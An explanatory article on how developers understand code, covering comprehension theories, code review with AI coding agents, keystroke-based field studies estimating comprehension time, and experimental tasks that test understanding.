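# How well professional developers understand code, how this is measured, and what it means for reviewing AI-generated code

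## What it means to understand a program

Program comprehension means finding out what source code does, how and why. Developers have to do this whenever they repair a fault, add a feature or check a colleague's changes. Researchers have studied it for about fifty years, but for most of that time they had no agreed definition.

A short function in the programming language Python shows how much the word "understand" can cover:

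```python
def units_to_order(stock, sold, minimum):
    left = stock - sold
    if left < minimum:
        return minimum - left
    return 0
```

At the simplest level, a reader can trace the steps, which takes only a knowledge of Python. With 50 units in stock, 45 sold and a minimum of 20, `left` becomes 5. Since 5 is below 20, the function returns 20 minus 5, which is 15. To state the function's purpose, a reader also needs some knowledge of shops. The function works out how many units to order so that a product returns to its minimum level after a period of sales. If single letters replaced the names, a reader could do all the arithmetic correctly and still not recognize that purpose.

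Predicting the effect of a change is harder. Replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" in the third line changes nothing, because when exactly 20 units are left the function still returns zero (20 minus 20). But if the shop ordered in fixed batches, so that the fourth line read `return 100`, the same edit would trigger an order for 100 units at that stock level, where the old version would order none.

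To judge whether the function is correct, the reader also needs the specification, which states what the code should do. If the shop's rule is to reorder as soon as stock falls to the minimum, and then to fill the shelf to its capacity of 60, the function breaks the rule, but nobody could discover that from these five lines alone.

### Understanding enough for the task

In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) found that hardly any comprehension experiments defined the term, which in practice meant whatever the experimental tasks measured. His definition covers both a person's deliberate attempt to work out what source code means and their "degree of accomplishment" in doing so. Researchers can assess the meaning on at least three dimensions: what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. The degree of accomplishment is a spectrum, and researchers place a person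 on it by comparing the person's mental model, their internal picture of how the program is built and behaves, with the real program, taking into account what the person is trying to do.

Wyrich deliberately confined his definition to source code. As *GazePrinter* (2026) explains, program comprehension can also cover architecture, diagrams and documentation, though many researchers use the term interchangeably with code comprehension. Comprehension differs from comprehensibility, which is a quality of the code. It also differs from readability, which is how easily someone can read the code, because a person can read a line easily without knowing what it is for.

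The reference to the developer's goals matters most here, because how much a developer needs to understand depends on the task. *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers* (Corritore and Wiedenbeck, 2000) starts from the common view that a programmer needs an "adequate" understanding of a program to change it safely, and asks what "adequate" means. To swap the comparison sign in `units_to_order`, a developer needs to understand only its five lines. To vouch for the function before a shop relies on it, the developer also needs to know the reordering rule and something about the code that supplies the three numbers.

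One objection is that this standard is too easy to meet, since a developer can always describe the task narrowly enough to have understood it. An experiment from the 1980s gives this objection some support. Littman and colleagues watched programmers modify a program. Some read systematically, following the flow of data through the whole program before changing anything, while others read only the parts that seemed relevant. The as-needed readers misjudged what their task required and made the change less successfully. The researchers' explanation was that reading the whole program had shown the systematic readers how the code they were changing interacted with code elsewhere.

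Reading a program systematically is impractical when it has hundreds of thousands of lines and only ten need to change. Koenemann and Robertson found in 1991 that programmers working on a larger program read only what they thought the modification required. Corritore and Wiedenbeck's experiment suggests that professionals can still build broad knowledge of a program over several tasks. They gave 30 professional programmers a program of about 800 lines to study and then, about a week later, to modify twice. On average, the programmers opened 75 percent of the files while studying, 46 percent during the first modification and 39 percent during the second. Their reading narrowed with each task, but across all the tasks they opened most of the files. The measure is coarse, since opening a file is not the same as reading it, and 800 lines is small by industrial standards. Still, the results are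 consistent with the idea that developers who stay with a program gradually learn more of it than any single task would justify.

### How developers build a mental model

Most theories of how people form a mental model of a program date from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and they differ on where the reader starts.

In bottom-up accounts, the reader starts with individual lines of code. Shneiderman and Mayer proposed in 1979 that programmers recognise what a small group of statements does, label it as a chunk, and combine these chunks into larger ones until they understand the purpose of the whole program. In Pennington's 1987 account, a reader who is new to some code first forms a program model, which covers the order in which things happen, and then a situation model, which describes the same code in terms of the outside world. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*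 (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) illustrates the difference with the statement `pcboards = pcboards - sold`, which is a subtraction in the program model and a reduction of the inventory by the number of circuit boards sold in the situation model.

In Brooks's top-down account, a reader forms a hypothesis about the program as soon as they have any information about it, breaks the hypothesis into smaller ones, and searches the code for evidence. The reader relies on beacons, which are familiar signs of what a piece of code is for. The name `units_to_order` is a beacon, and many readers will have guessed the function's purpose from it before reaching the subtraction. A hypothesis can fail because the reader finds no code to support it, one piece of code fits several hypotheses, or some code remains that no hypothesis explains.

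Top-down reading is fast, but it depends on experience. Soloway and Ehrlich found that experts did significantly better on code that followed the usual patterns than on code that broke them. This suggests that a reader who trusts a beacon may not look further, and a misleading function name will then leave them confident in a wrong mental model.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined these accounts in the integrated metamodel. It has three processes, which build the program model, the situation model and a top-down model of goals. All three use and add to the same store of knowledge, and a developer can switch between them at any moment. For example, a developer reading unfamiliar code line by line might notice two values being swapped inside a loop, a common sign of sorting. The developer then supposes that the code sorts something and switches to working top-down, looking for what it sorts and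 in what order. On reaching a section they don't recognise, the developer returns to reading line by line.

The evidence for switching is reasonable, though mostly observational. When von Mayrhauser and Vans surveyed the experiments, only one study of these elements of cognition had used a program of more than 40,000 lines, and Pennington's programs had about 200. Later work with professionals broadly agrees with von Mayrhauser and Vans. Corritore and Wiedenbeck treated opening documentation as a sign of top-down reading and opening detailed code as a sign of bottom-up reading. Their programmers opened 75 percent of both kinds of file during the study period. By the second modification, they opened 15 percent of the documentation but 55 percent of the detailed code. The direction of reading changed with the task and with what the programmers already knew.

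Von Mayrhauser and Vans cautioned that most of the models assume the reader wants to understand all of the code, and may describe narrow tasks badly. Checking someone else's change is one such task.

### The path of a change

In most professional teams, a developer edits code on a branch, a version kept separate from the shared code, and then opens a pull request, which shows the changed lines with a written description. Automated tests usually run at this point. In code review, one or more colleagues read the change, ask questions and point out problems, and the author revises it until the reviewers are satisfied. Finally, someone merges the branch into the shared code. *Modern Code Review*, a case study at Google that drew on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes, describes lightweight, tool-based review as the norm across a wide range of open-source and industrial software.

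On GitHub, a widely used website for storing and sharing code, a reviewer can comment without taking a position, approve the change, or request changes that the author should make before merging (GitHub, *Pull request reviews*). Administrators can require approvals before anyone merges, and authors cannot approve their own pull requests.

An approval signals that a change is ready to merge, but not how well the reviewer understood it. A colleague who followed every path through the code and one who skimmed the description leave the same record. If Brooks was right that readers form their first hypothesis from the first information they receive, then most reviewers have a theory of the change from its author's description before they see any of the code.

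### What AI tools leave to the developer

Most current AI coding tools use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and code and produces code from instructions. The tools differ in how much of the path above they cover.

An autocomplete tool suggests code while the developer types. The developer can accept the suggestion, scroll to another one or dismiss it (Treude and Gerosa, 2025, *How Developers Interact with AI*). The developer still decides what to build and where each piece goes, and usually has to judge only a small amount of new code at a time.

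In an LLM chat, the developer describes a problem and receives an explanation or a block of code, then copies or adapts the code or asks a follow-up question. The blocks are long and complete, but the developer still has to fit them into the program and run the result.

A coding agent takes over much of that work too. It plans steps, moves between files, runs code and revises its own output. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) likens using one to working with a fellow engineer. A developer assigns a task to GitHub's Copilot agent as if to a colleague, and the agent explores the code, makes the changes, runs the tests and tags the developer for review (GitHub, 2025). According to GitHub's *About coding agent*, it also writes the pull request description, so the reviewer's first hypothesis about the change now comes from the system that produced the code. GitHub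 also uses the name Copilot for its autocomplete and chat tools, so it is hard to tell from a product's name how someone used it.

A developer who delegates in this way reviews the code instead of writing it. GitHub's rules partly reflect this change. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that the person who assigned a task to Copilot cannot approve the resulting pull request, and that Copilot's approvals do not count towards the required number.

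Reading the code is only part of the work left to developers who use agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of these developers and found that they also decide what to delegate, when to step in, which of the agent's actions to allow and whether to accept the code. An action such as running a command or reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code. Among respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The respondents came from social media and a platform for paid participants, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general.

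*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers delegated review to agents more extensively than any other supervisory work it examined. Some still read the code themselves after several rounds of agent review, reasoning that "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

### Comprehension time and comprehension score

Wyrich's definition covers both the act of trying to understand software and how well the developer succeeds, which require different measurements. Comprehension time is how long the developer spends trying, whether or not they succeed. A comprehension score measures how well they have understood the software, for instance by counting correct answers or faults found.

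Suppose a shop complains that it is ordering too much stock, and two developers each spend forty minutes on `units_to_order` and the program around it. The first rereads the function several times and wrongly concludes that it also updates the shop's inventory record, when it only calculates a number. The second traces the function's inputs to their source and finds that the program has already subtracted the day's sales from `stock` before the function subtracts them again. Their comprehension times are equal, but only the second developer could answer questions about the program correctly or fix it.

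In a field study that Wyrich describes, Xia and colleagues attributed about 58 percent of professionals' working time to comprehension. Such figures measure effort and therefore don't show how much the professionals understood.

In experiments, too, time and correctness can measure different things. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) discusses work by Ajami and colleagues which suggests that time reflects how difficult code is, while errors reflect how far it departs from what readers expect. If code is misleading, a single score that combines time and correctness can hide the problem. Researchers often collect both. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), a survey of 95 papers, the most common combination of measures was correctness and time, used in 23 papers.

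In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five senior engineers to rank eight pieces of code by difficulty, then tested 44 students on the same pieces. The time students took to answer questions about the code's inputs and outputs matched the engineers' ranking better than any other measure, including the correctness of the answers. This supports using time to gauge which code is hard for people in general. Because the engineers ranked only the code, it gives no reason to think that a particular person who spent longer on a piece of code understood it better or worse. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programming with GitHub Copilot, concludes that a finished task is also weak evidence of understanding, because people can produce working code that they cannot explain.

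## Measuring comprehension time in developers' daily work

Researchers have long justified studying program comprehension by saying that it takes up half of a developer's time. In the 2010s, two groups tested this by recording developers' keystrokes and mouse movements as they worked, and estimated 70 percent and 58 percent. Both groups had to infer comprehension from these recordings. A developer who is thinking hard about a program may not type, click or scroll, so the groups had to decide how to count the pauses.

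### The claim that comprehension takes half of a developer's time

In a 1979 book, Zelkowitz, Shaw and Gannon estimated that comprehension takes more than half of the time spent on maintenance, the work of repairing and extending software after release. A few years later, Fjeldstad and Hamlen put comprehension at about half of developers' time. Later papers cite both works together with a 1989 article by Corbi. *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence in all three as anecdotal.

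The estimate that comprehension takes half of maintenance time covers only part of development. *Quantifying Program Comprehension with Interaction Data* (Minelli, Mocci and colleagues, 2014) tries to convert it into a share of all development, using an estimate that maintenance accounts for 55 to 95 percent of a system's total cost. It concludes that comprehension takes 30 to 50 percent overall. This figure is rough because the calculation treats a share of cost as a share of time.

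Another figure changed meaning as researchers cited it. Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) found in *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information* that developers spent 35 percent of their time on the mechanics of navigation, such as scrolling and switching between files. Xia and colleagues cite the same 35 percent as time spent understanding a program. But a developer who scrolls back to a function they read ten minutes ago may not be learning anything new.

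The 2014 study by Minelli and colleagues was an early attempt to replace such estimates with recordings. Their software recorded when a developer opened a piece of code, inspected a running program or finished an edit. It didn't record individual keystrokes, so the researchers knew when an edit ended but not when it began. They assumed that each navigation step took half a second and that edits and inspections filled a fixed fraction of the time around them, and they counted the remaining time as understanding.

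Seven Smalltalk developers spent 54 percent of their time understanding code if edits and inspections filled 90 percent of those intervals, and 88 percent if edits and inspections filled only 10 percent. For 15 master's students working in Java, the range was 56 to 94 percent. The researchers concluded that earlier work had underestimated comprehension. However, each range starts only slightly above the old claim of one half, and its width comes entirely from the assumptions about the intervals. To narrow the ranges, the researchers needed to record the typing itself.

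### Two field studies

Minelli, Mocci and Lanza (2015), in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, did this with a new version of their recorder, DFlow. It captured every keystroke and mouse movement inside Pharo, an integrated development environment (IDE) for Smalltalk. An IDE is the program in which a developer edits, searches, runs and debugs code. Eighteen people answered a call on a Pharo mailing list: seven professionals, nine doctoral students and two master's students. They worked on their own projects and started and stopped the recording themselves. DFlow collected about 197 hours of work in 738 sessions.

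Xia and colleagues wanted to study more professionals and more of their work, since developers also read web pages and documents to understand code. Their recorder, ActivitySpace, ran in the background on Windows computers and tracked activity in web browsers and document editors as well as IDEs. It stored the time and active window for each event, plus the item under the pointer for each mouse click.

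The participants worked for two outsourcing companies in China, on seven projects with between 300,000 and 11 million lines of code. The researchers invited all 410 developers on these projects, and 83 agreed to two weeks of recording. The researchers excluded four people with less than five hours of data and a newcomer who had worked 96 hours. That left 78 professionals and 3,148 hours of data.

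Xia and colleagues say the earlier dataset covers 700 working hours, but Minelli and colleagues, who collected it, report 197. Xia and colleagues may have confused the hours with the 738 sessions. By the original paper's count, the later study covers 16 times as many hours, rather than four or five times as many.

Neither study covers a whole working day. In the study of 78 people, the 3,148 recorded hours average about four hours per person per day over ten working days. The rest of the day, including long meetings and lunch, is missing from the data. The 58 percent of time that developers spent on comprehension therefore amounts to about two hours and twenty minutes on a typical day. Developers may also have gained an understanding of code by talking to colleagues, which a keystroke recorder would not capture.

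### From keystrokes to comprehension time

Both groups turned the raw events into activities in the same general way. They split the events into sprees, labelled each spree, and then dealt with the time between sprees.

A spree is a run of events in which no pause lasts longer than one second. If a developer types `left = stock - sold` without stopping, that is one spree. If they then look at the screen for three seconds before typing the next line, that line starts a new spree. A spree also ends when the developer moves to another window.

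The one-second limit is based on the psychological refractory period, the delay in people's response to a second stimulus while they are still processing the first. Minelli and colleagues used it to estimate that a developer takes one second to move from a physical action, such as typing, to reflecting or planning. Xia and colleagues used the same limit.

ActivitySpace then labelled each spree as navigation, editing or comprehension by applying these rules in order:

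1. It checked where on the screen the spree took place. Activity in the console, where a program prints its output, counted as comprehension. Activity in the file explorer, a search window, a browser's address bar or a page of search results counted as navigation.
2. If the location did not settle the matter, it labelled the individual events. Ordinary keystrokes counted as editing. Shortcuts counted according to their function, so the shortcut for "find" was navigation and the shortcut for stepping through a running program was comprehension. A click on a scroll bar or a list of files was navigation, and a click on most other things was comprehension.
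3. If the spree consisted only of mouse movement or turns of the mouse wheel, it counted as comprehension.
4. If more than half of the labelled events were editing, the spree counted as editing.
5. If navigation events outnumbered comprehension events, the spree counted as navigation. Otherwise it counted as comprehension.

The rule about mouse movement has some support from screen recordings of several sessions, in which Minelli and colleagues found that developers often moved the pointer along the code as they read it. Other rules are more arbitrary. For example, scrolling through a file with the mouse wheel counts as comprehension, but clicking on the scroll bar counts as navigation.

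Finally, Xia and colleagues calculated comprehension time by adding the lengths of the comprehension sprees and of any pauses between them that lasted more than one second and less than five minutes. They chose the five-minute limit because their observations and interviews suggested that longer gaps were usually breaks or chats with coworkers.

### A worked example

The following stretch of work is invented, but it shows how much the pauses can contribute.

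| Duration | What the recorder captures | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Typing in the code editor | Editing |
| 12 seconds | Nothing | Comprehension |
| 3 seconds | Clicks in the file explorer | Navigation |
| 40 seconds | Nothing | Comprehension |
| 5 seconds | Mouse movement over the code | Comprehension |
| 6 minutes | Nothing | Left out as a break |
| 7 seconds | Typing in the code editor | Editing |

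Excluding the six-minute gap, the developer worked for 75 seconds and spent 57 of them (12 + 40 + 5), or 76 percent, on comprehension. Only five of those 57 seconds contain any recorded activity.

Now suppose the researchers had treated every pause of more than 30 seconds as a break. The 40-second pause would drop out of both the comprehension time and the total, leaving 17 seconds of comprehension in 35 seconds of work, or 49 percent. The share would fall by more than a third even though the developer did the same things.

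How a study treats long gaps also affects its percentage. Minelli and colleagues discarded any gap of more than five minutes, as the example does. Xia and colleagues ended a working session only after an hour without events. They excluded gaps between five minutes and an hour from comprehension time but appear to have kept them in the total. If so, the developer in the example would have spent 57 of 435 seconds on comprehension, or 13 percent. The effect is this large only because the example is short and contains a long gap. It would be much smaller in two weeks of real data, but it would still make the two studies' percentages harder to compare.

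### What the two studies found

The average shares of recorded time were as follows.

| Activity | Minelli and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Navigation | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Editing | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Moving and resizing windows | 13.8% | No separate category |
| Outside the IDE | 7.9% | No separate category |
| Other | No separate category | 13.4% |

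Xia and colleagues found that comprehension took between 52 and 64 percent of developers' time across the seven projects, and that the share also varied with seniority, programming language and project phase. They reported navigation separately because researchers disagree about whether it is part of comprehension. Including it brings the overall share to 82 percent, compared with 73 percent for the Pharo developers. Which study reports the larger share therefore depends on whether navigation is counted.

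The large difference in navigation probably comes more from how the studies counted it than from how the developers worked. Minelli and colleagues counted a spree as navigation only if it included a specific browsing or searching action in Pharo, whereas Xia and colleagues counted all activity in certain parts of the screen, including a browser's search results.

Recording the browser showed that developers spent more comprehension time in web browsers than in IDEs. Of the 58 percent, 27 points came from web browsers, 20 from IDEs and 10 from document editors. The researchers sorted a sample of 3,000 of the web pages by purpose. About 43 percent were for finding solutions to a problem, 24 percent were for testing or debugging, and 14 percent were for managing the project or the company, such as a system for submitting monthly reports. The study also counted time spent reading email in the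 browser as comprehension, because developers read about faults there.

The 58 percent therefore covers much more than code comprehension as Wyrich defines it. A developer reading an answer on a programming forum may be working out what a line of code does or learning how to install a tool. The 20 points from IDEs are closer to time spent on the code itself, but they still include the pauses.

### Whether a pause is thought

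Pauses account for 65.5 of the 69.9 percentage points that the 2015 study counts as understanding time. Mouse movement without clicks adds 3.5 points, and inspecting running programs adds 0.9. The recordings therefore contain about four points of activity that looks like comprehension. For the rest of the understanding time, DFlow detected no activity.

Minelli and colleagues state explicitly that they assume developers spent pauses understanding code, and they acknowledge that a developer might have been checking a phone. They also point out that some of the time outside the IDE probably went on reading documentation, which their model ignores, and they believe that the two errors cancel out. But time outside the IDE was only about 8 percent of the total. If an eighth of the pause time had nothing to do with understanding, the first error would be larger than the second, even if developers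 had spent all their time outside the IDE reading documentation.

Another difficulty, besides phones and chats, is that a developer may pause to wait for a program to compile, to choose a name for a new function or to decide what to write next. Minelli and colleagues deliberately counted planning as understanding. Planning a change requires some grasp of the existing code, but it is not the same as working out what that code does. The psychological refractory period cannot be used to separate these cases either, because it concerns how soon a new mental process can begin, not what the person then thinks about.

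The paper ends with a reassurance for developers who stare at their screens: "The motionless staring at the screen is thus legitimized." The data cannot support this, because the method assumed that motionless staring was understanding.

The students do not appear to have raised the published average, although they dominate the data. Three doctoral students supplied about 86 percent of the hours, and the seven professionals together supplied about 19 hours. The average also gives each session equal weight, so one student with 407 short sessions accounts for 55 percent of it. Weighting by recorded hours instead puts comprehension at about 68 percent of the time, and the figure for the professionals alone is about 71 percent. Nineteen hours is very little data, however, and the professionals' figure depends on the same rule about pauses.

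Minelli and colleagues also reported that understanding time rose with the number of times a developer left the IDE during a session, with a correlation of 0.63. They took this as evidence that interruptions slow comprehension. A simpler explanation is session length. The analysis compared total minutes of understanding with total departures, and longer sessions tend to have more of both, so some correlation would appear even if interruptions did not slow comprehension.

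Xia and colleagues checked their tool's accuracy by recording two developers for four hours each, on video as well as with ActivitySpace, and then going through the videos with them to see whether the tool's labels were right. Comprehension took up 58.26 percent of one developer's time according to the tool and 58.31 percent according to the manual labels. For the other developer, the figures were 62.38 and 62.30 percent. No category differed by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

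The agreement is close, but as the researchers describe the check, the developers judged the sprees and not the pauses between them. If the tool's total and the manual total both included the pauses under the same rule, much of the agreement was guaranteed. The check gives some confidence that ActivitySpace can tell reading from editing when a developer is active, but it doesn't test whether a developer who sat still for 40 seconds was thinking about the program. Asking the two developers what they had been doing during a random selection of pauses would have tested that, as far as they could remember.

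Xia and colleagues also varied the lower limit on pauses. Comprehension fell from 61 percent with a half-second limit to 53 percent with a 1.5-second limit, while navigation rose from 17 to 31 percent. They concluded that the choice did not affect their findings, because comprehension stayed above half, but the eight-point shift is large compared with the 12-point spread between their projects. This analysis also gives 58.9 percent for the one-second limit, which is slightly inconsistent with the 57.6 percent in the main results.

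They did not vary the five-minute limit in the same way, and the worked example suggests that it could matter more. How much more depends on whether the pauses mostly lasted a few seconds or a few minutes, which neither field study reports. If most of the pause time came in stretches of under 20 seconds between edits, it would be fairly safe to assume the developer was still occupied with the code. Pauses of three or four minutes are much harder to interpret.

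The most reliable result is that developers spent only about 5 percent of their recorded time editing, meaning pressing keys that change code. The figure was similar in both studies, even though the developers, languages and projects were very different. Developers evidently spend far more time on some combination of reading, thinking, planning and waiting, but the recordings do not show how much of that is comprehension.

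### What observation, interviews and surveys add

Researchers can learn more about a pause by watching the developer or asking them about it, but this takes much more effort per hour of data. In the laboratory study by Ko and colleagues, ten students with good knowledge of Java each spent 70 minutes on five repairs and extensions to a drawing program of about 500 lines. Two of the researchers then recorded the start and end of every action in the screen recordings, which took them three to four hours per recording.

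The results differ considerably from those of the field studies. The students spent about a fifth of their time reading code, a fifth editing it, a quarter searching and following connections between parts of the code, and a tenth testing the program. Editing took four times the share it did in the keystroke data. This may be partly because students working on a small program with a time limit write more, but the method probably contributed too. A human observer who sees someone pause for two seconds in the middle of a line will tend to count the whole line as editing, whereas the recorders count the pause as comprehension.

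The videos also show whether the reading was useful. On average, 88 percent of the students' searches led to nothing they used later, and they spent about 25 of their 70 minutes inspecting irrelevant code. In one task, the drawing area did not display properly after the user resized the window. Eight of the nine students who tried the task searched for a method with "paint" in its name and ended up at one unrelated to the fault. In Brooks's terms, they followed a misleading beacon. A keystroke recorder would have logged their careful reading of that method as comprehension time, just like the reading that eventually led to the cause.

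Even so, the researchers had to infer from the screen what the students were looking for. In think-aloud observation, developers say what they are doing and thinking while they work. Roehm and colleagues used it to observe 28 developers for 45 minutes each and find out what strategies, sources and tools they used and what information they lacked. A log doesn't record information that a developer needed but never found. Someone who says "I'm still trying to see where this number comes from" also explains a pause that would otherwise be ambiguous. Minelli and colleagues proposed using think-aloud observation to check their model.

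Xia and colleagues argue that developers in think-aloud studies may behave differently because researchers are watching and they have to keep talking. Roehm and colleagues observed developers for about 21 hours in total and did not measure comprehension time. Researchers could usefully combine the two methods by running a keystroke recorder during think-aloud sessions and checking how many of the pauses developers filled with talk about the code.

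Surveys reach many more people. Maalej and colleagues followed up the work of Roehm's group by asking 1,477 respondents which kinds of knowledge matter for comprehension and how developers find and share it. People can answer such questions from experience, but they are less reliable about how they divide their time. After reading the results of Xia's study, one participant admitted they had never noticed that they spent more time in the browser than in the IDE.

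To find out what makes comprehension slow, Xia and colleagues interviewed ten of the 78 developers and replayed recordings of 200 randomly chosen sessions in which a developer had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. In one session, a developer had spent over two hours on a requirements document whose description of the rules for transferring a fund was too brief and unclear.

The interviews and the replays did not always agree. Five of the ten developers said they were slowed down by unfamiliarity with the business logic, meaning the rules of the activity that the software serves, such as the shop's rule for reordering stock in `units_to_order`. The researchers did not assign any of the 200 sessions to this cause. This is unsurprising, because a replay shows which file a developer had open, but not whether the developer knew the business logic.

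By contrast, only three of the ten interviewees agreed that having to refine web searches was a major cause of long comprehension times, although the researchers found repeated searching or browsing through results in 83 of the 200 sessions. Developers may not remember a string of failed searches as a difficulty in understanding code, if they remember it at all. All ten interviewees agreed with the 58 percent figure when the researchers showed it to them, but this is weak support for the figure because they could check it only against their memory of how they had spent the two weeks.

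Interviews can also reveal problems with the recording. One developer said that after several unsuccessful searches he might forget what he was looking for and end up reading the news. ActivitySpace filtered out news and shopping sites using keywords in page titles, which probably caught most such visits. But almost 4 percent of the 3,000 web pages in the sample still had nothing to do with work.

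### Measuring developers who use AI tools

Xia and colleagues collected their data in about 2016, before developers had LLM chats or coding agents. Developers can now give these tools much of the work that the study recorded in the browser, such as looking up an error message and trying the answers one by one, so the 58 percent figure may no longer hold.

It is unclear whether LLMs have increased or reduced the time developers spend understanding code. *A Retrospective on How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Information About Code*, written about two decades after Ko, Myers and colleagues' original experiment, leaves open whether LLMs will reduce the time developers spend navigating code. It also argues that LLMs are wrong often enough to make comprehension more important, because somebody has to find the mistakes. A developer might therefore spend less time searching for code and more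 time checking it.

Running ActivitySpace again on developers who use coding agents would not settle the question, because its rules would misclassify much of their work. Typing an instruction to an agent would usually count as editing because it involves ordinary keystrokes, even though the developer has not touched the code. If the developer then sat still while the agent worked, a four-minute wait would count as comprehension and a six-minute wait as a break.

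Approvals would cause a similar problem. Under the rules above, a click on an ordinary button usually counts as comprehension. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, many developers said they often approved an agent's actions without close review. ActivitySpace would probably have recorded each of those clicks as comprehension.

A new study could avoid some of these errors by logging when the agent is running, what it shows on the screen and whether the developer has opened the changed files. Eye tracking could help distinguish reading from waiting.

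## Testing how well someone has understood code

Recordings of people's work cannot show how well they understand code, so researchers give them a piece of code and a task that should be possible only for someone who has understood it. In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, Dror Feitelson describes such an experiment as a challenge in which participants prove their understanding by performing the task. However, people can often complete the task without understanding much of the code.

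### What each task can prove

In a recall task, participants read some code and then write it out from memory. The idea comes from research on chess, where expert players easily memorise meaningful positions but are not good at memorising random ones. This suggests that people remember things better when they understand them. Shneiderman found more than 40 years ago that programmers who recalled a program better were also better at modifying it. Accurate recall is some evidence of understanding, but anyone with a good memory could reproduce the five lines of `units_to_order` without knowing what they are for. Someone who understood the function perfectly might also fail by starting with `if left >= minimum: return 0`, which has the same effect but differs from the original. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* surveyed 95 papers, of which only seven used recall.

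Asking participants questions about the code is the most common method, used in 33 papers. Some questions require more understanding than others. A participant can say which variable the function compares with `minimum` just by finding a word in the code, but has to follow the logic to say when the shop orders nothing. Participants can also guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. One experiment tested whether people remembered a variable's name by offering "fill pathname", "full mathname", "full pathname" and "full pathnum", only one of which makes sense as a name. In another 22 papers, participants wrote a summary of the code. This is harder to guess, though a participant may just paraphrase the function's name. Summaries also need human graders with an agreed marking scheme.

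In 26 papers, participants had to predict a program's output. They can do this correctly by following the steps for one particular input, as with the arithmetic in `units_to_order`, without recognising the code's purpose. Feitelson considers the task a better test of comprehension if the researchers take the code away before they reveal the input, because participants then have to rely on their mental model. Participants may also be able to guess the output for some inputs. With 50 units in stock, 10 sold and a minimum of 20, the answer is zero, which a participant might guess because it is the only number in the code.

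How much understanding it takes to find a fault depends on the fault. A reader can spot a syntax error, which breaks the rules of the language, by scanning the code without knowing what it does. A call to the wrong function is harder to find because the line looks normal and the reader has to know what it should achieve. A fault of omission may be the hardest, because the reader has to notice that something is missing when nothing on the page is wrong. Researchers often plant the fault themselves as a mutation, a method they have also applied to code that people wrote with AI help. Planting a fault can leave clues to it. In one experiment, a program called a function that made a letter lowercase when it should have called one that capitalised it, and the capitalising function was still in the code, unused, which hinted at the fault.

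Modifying a program is the test closest to real work. A successful change shows that the participant understood enough to make that change, which fits Wyrich's definition of comprehension well. But a developer can make some changes mechanically, such as moving a block of lines into a separate function without knowing what the lines do. A failed change is also ambiguous, because the participant may have understood the code but designed a poor solution. For this reason, the survey of 95 papers describes fixing and extending code as better suited to studies of maintenance than to studies of comprehension alone.

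Finally, researchers can ask participants to rate their own understanding or how easy the code is to understand. These ratings measure confidence and prove nothing about the code. *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) describes an experiment by Nielebock and colleagues in which participants found comments helpful, although the comments did not affect how well they understood the code. Even so, seven of the 95 papers relied entirely on participants' opinions. Approving code in review resembles this task more than it resembles any of the others.

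Wyrich reports that few studies have checked whether people who do well on one of these tasks also tend to do well on the others, and that most of those studies found no correlation between common measures. Two comprehension experiments can therefore be measuring different things. Using several tasks in the same experiment, as Feitelson suggests, captures more of what comprehension involves.

### Combining time and correctness

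Researchers who record both time and correctness can report them separately or merge them into one score. Feitelson describes two main ways to do the latter. Bergersen and colleagues rank people first by how many parts of a task they completed correctly, and use time only to separate those who completed every part. Beniamini and colleagues divide the correctness score by the time taken to get a rate of correct answers.

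Suppose Anna and Ben take a three-part test on `units_to_order`. They have to predict its output for one input, state its purpose, and say what it returns when the remaining stock equals the minimum. Anna gets all three right in 12 minutes. Ben takes five minutes and gets only the third wrong.

| | Correct parts | Minutes | Position by parts completed | Correct parts per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
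| Anna | 3 | 12 | First | 0.25 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | Second | 0.40 |

Anna wins under the first rule and Ben under the second. The right rule depends on what the test is for. Ben's speed is relevant if the aim is to find out which of two versions of a function people can read more quickly. But if he and Anna are going to review changes to the ordering system, his mistake about the boundary matters more than the seven minutes he saved.

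With a single question, both rules rank a fast wrong answer below a slow right one, but the person who answered correctly did not necessarily understand the code better. The person who answered wrongly may have misunderstood the code completely, or may have understood nearly all of it and been misled by one name. They might also have found the right answer if they had kept going. Feitelson suggests treating their time as a lower limit on how long they would have needed to answer correctly. The slow participant may have found the code difficult or may just be careful. Chin and Holmes cite two studies by Scalabrino and colleagues in which professionals took longer than students but performed better, so ranking those participants by speed would have put the professionals below the students.

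The same problem arises when researchers compare tools. In *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension* (Bouraffa, Fuhrmann and Maalej, 2023), 20 people had to find and explain features in an app of about 15,000 lines. Half used ordinary tabs, and half could arrange the files freely on a large canvas. The canvas group finished sooner, but the tab group marked the relevant lines more accurately. The researchers found no significant overall effect on comprehension, though with ten people in each group they could have detected only a large one.

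The measured time also depends on when researchers stop the clock. Typing an answer can take as long as understanding a short piece of code. Hofmeister and colleagues therefore stopped the clock when participants signalled that they had understood the code, and only then let them type. They also let participants who answered wrongly try again, which raises the question of whether failed attempts should count towards the time.

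### Who took part and what they read

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* is a mapping study, which describes how researchers have worked in a field without pooling their results. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner searched for peer-reviewed papers from 1979 to 2019 that measured how well people understood specific lines of code. They limited the search to bottom-up comprehension, so their figures do not cover research on how people navigate large systems.

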